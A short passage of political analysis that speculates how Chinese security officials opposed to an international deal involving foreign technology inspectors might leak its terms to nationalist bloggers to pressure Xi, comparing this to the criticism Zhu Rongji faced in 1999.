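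The security services could also use nationalist opinion to oppose a deal. An official who had lost the argument in private could leak the terms to a sympathetic blogger, and the resulting anger would give Xi a reason to reconsider. A published list of concessions helped Zhu Rongji's critics in much the same way in 1999. Leaking would be much riskier for Xi's officials than complaining was for those critics, but some might see it as their patriotic duty if they believed that foreign inspectors threatened the country's most valuable technology.
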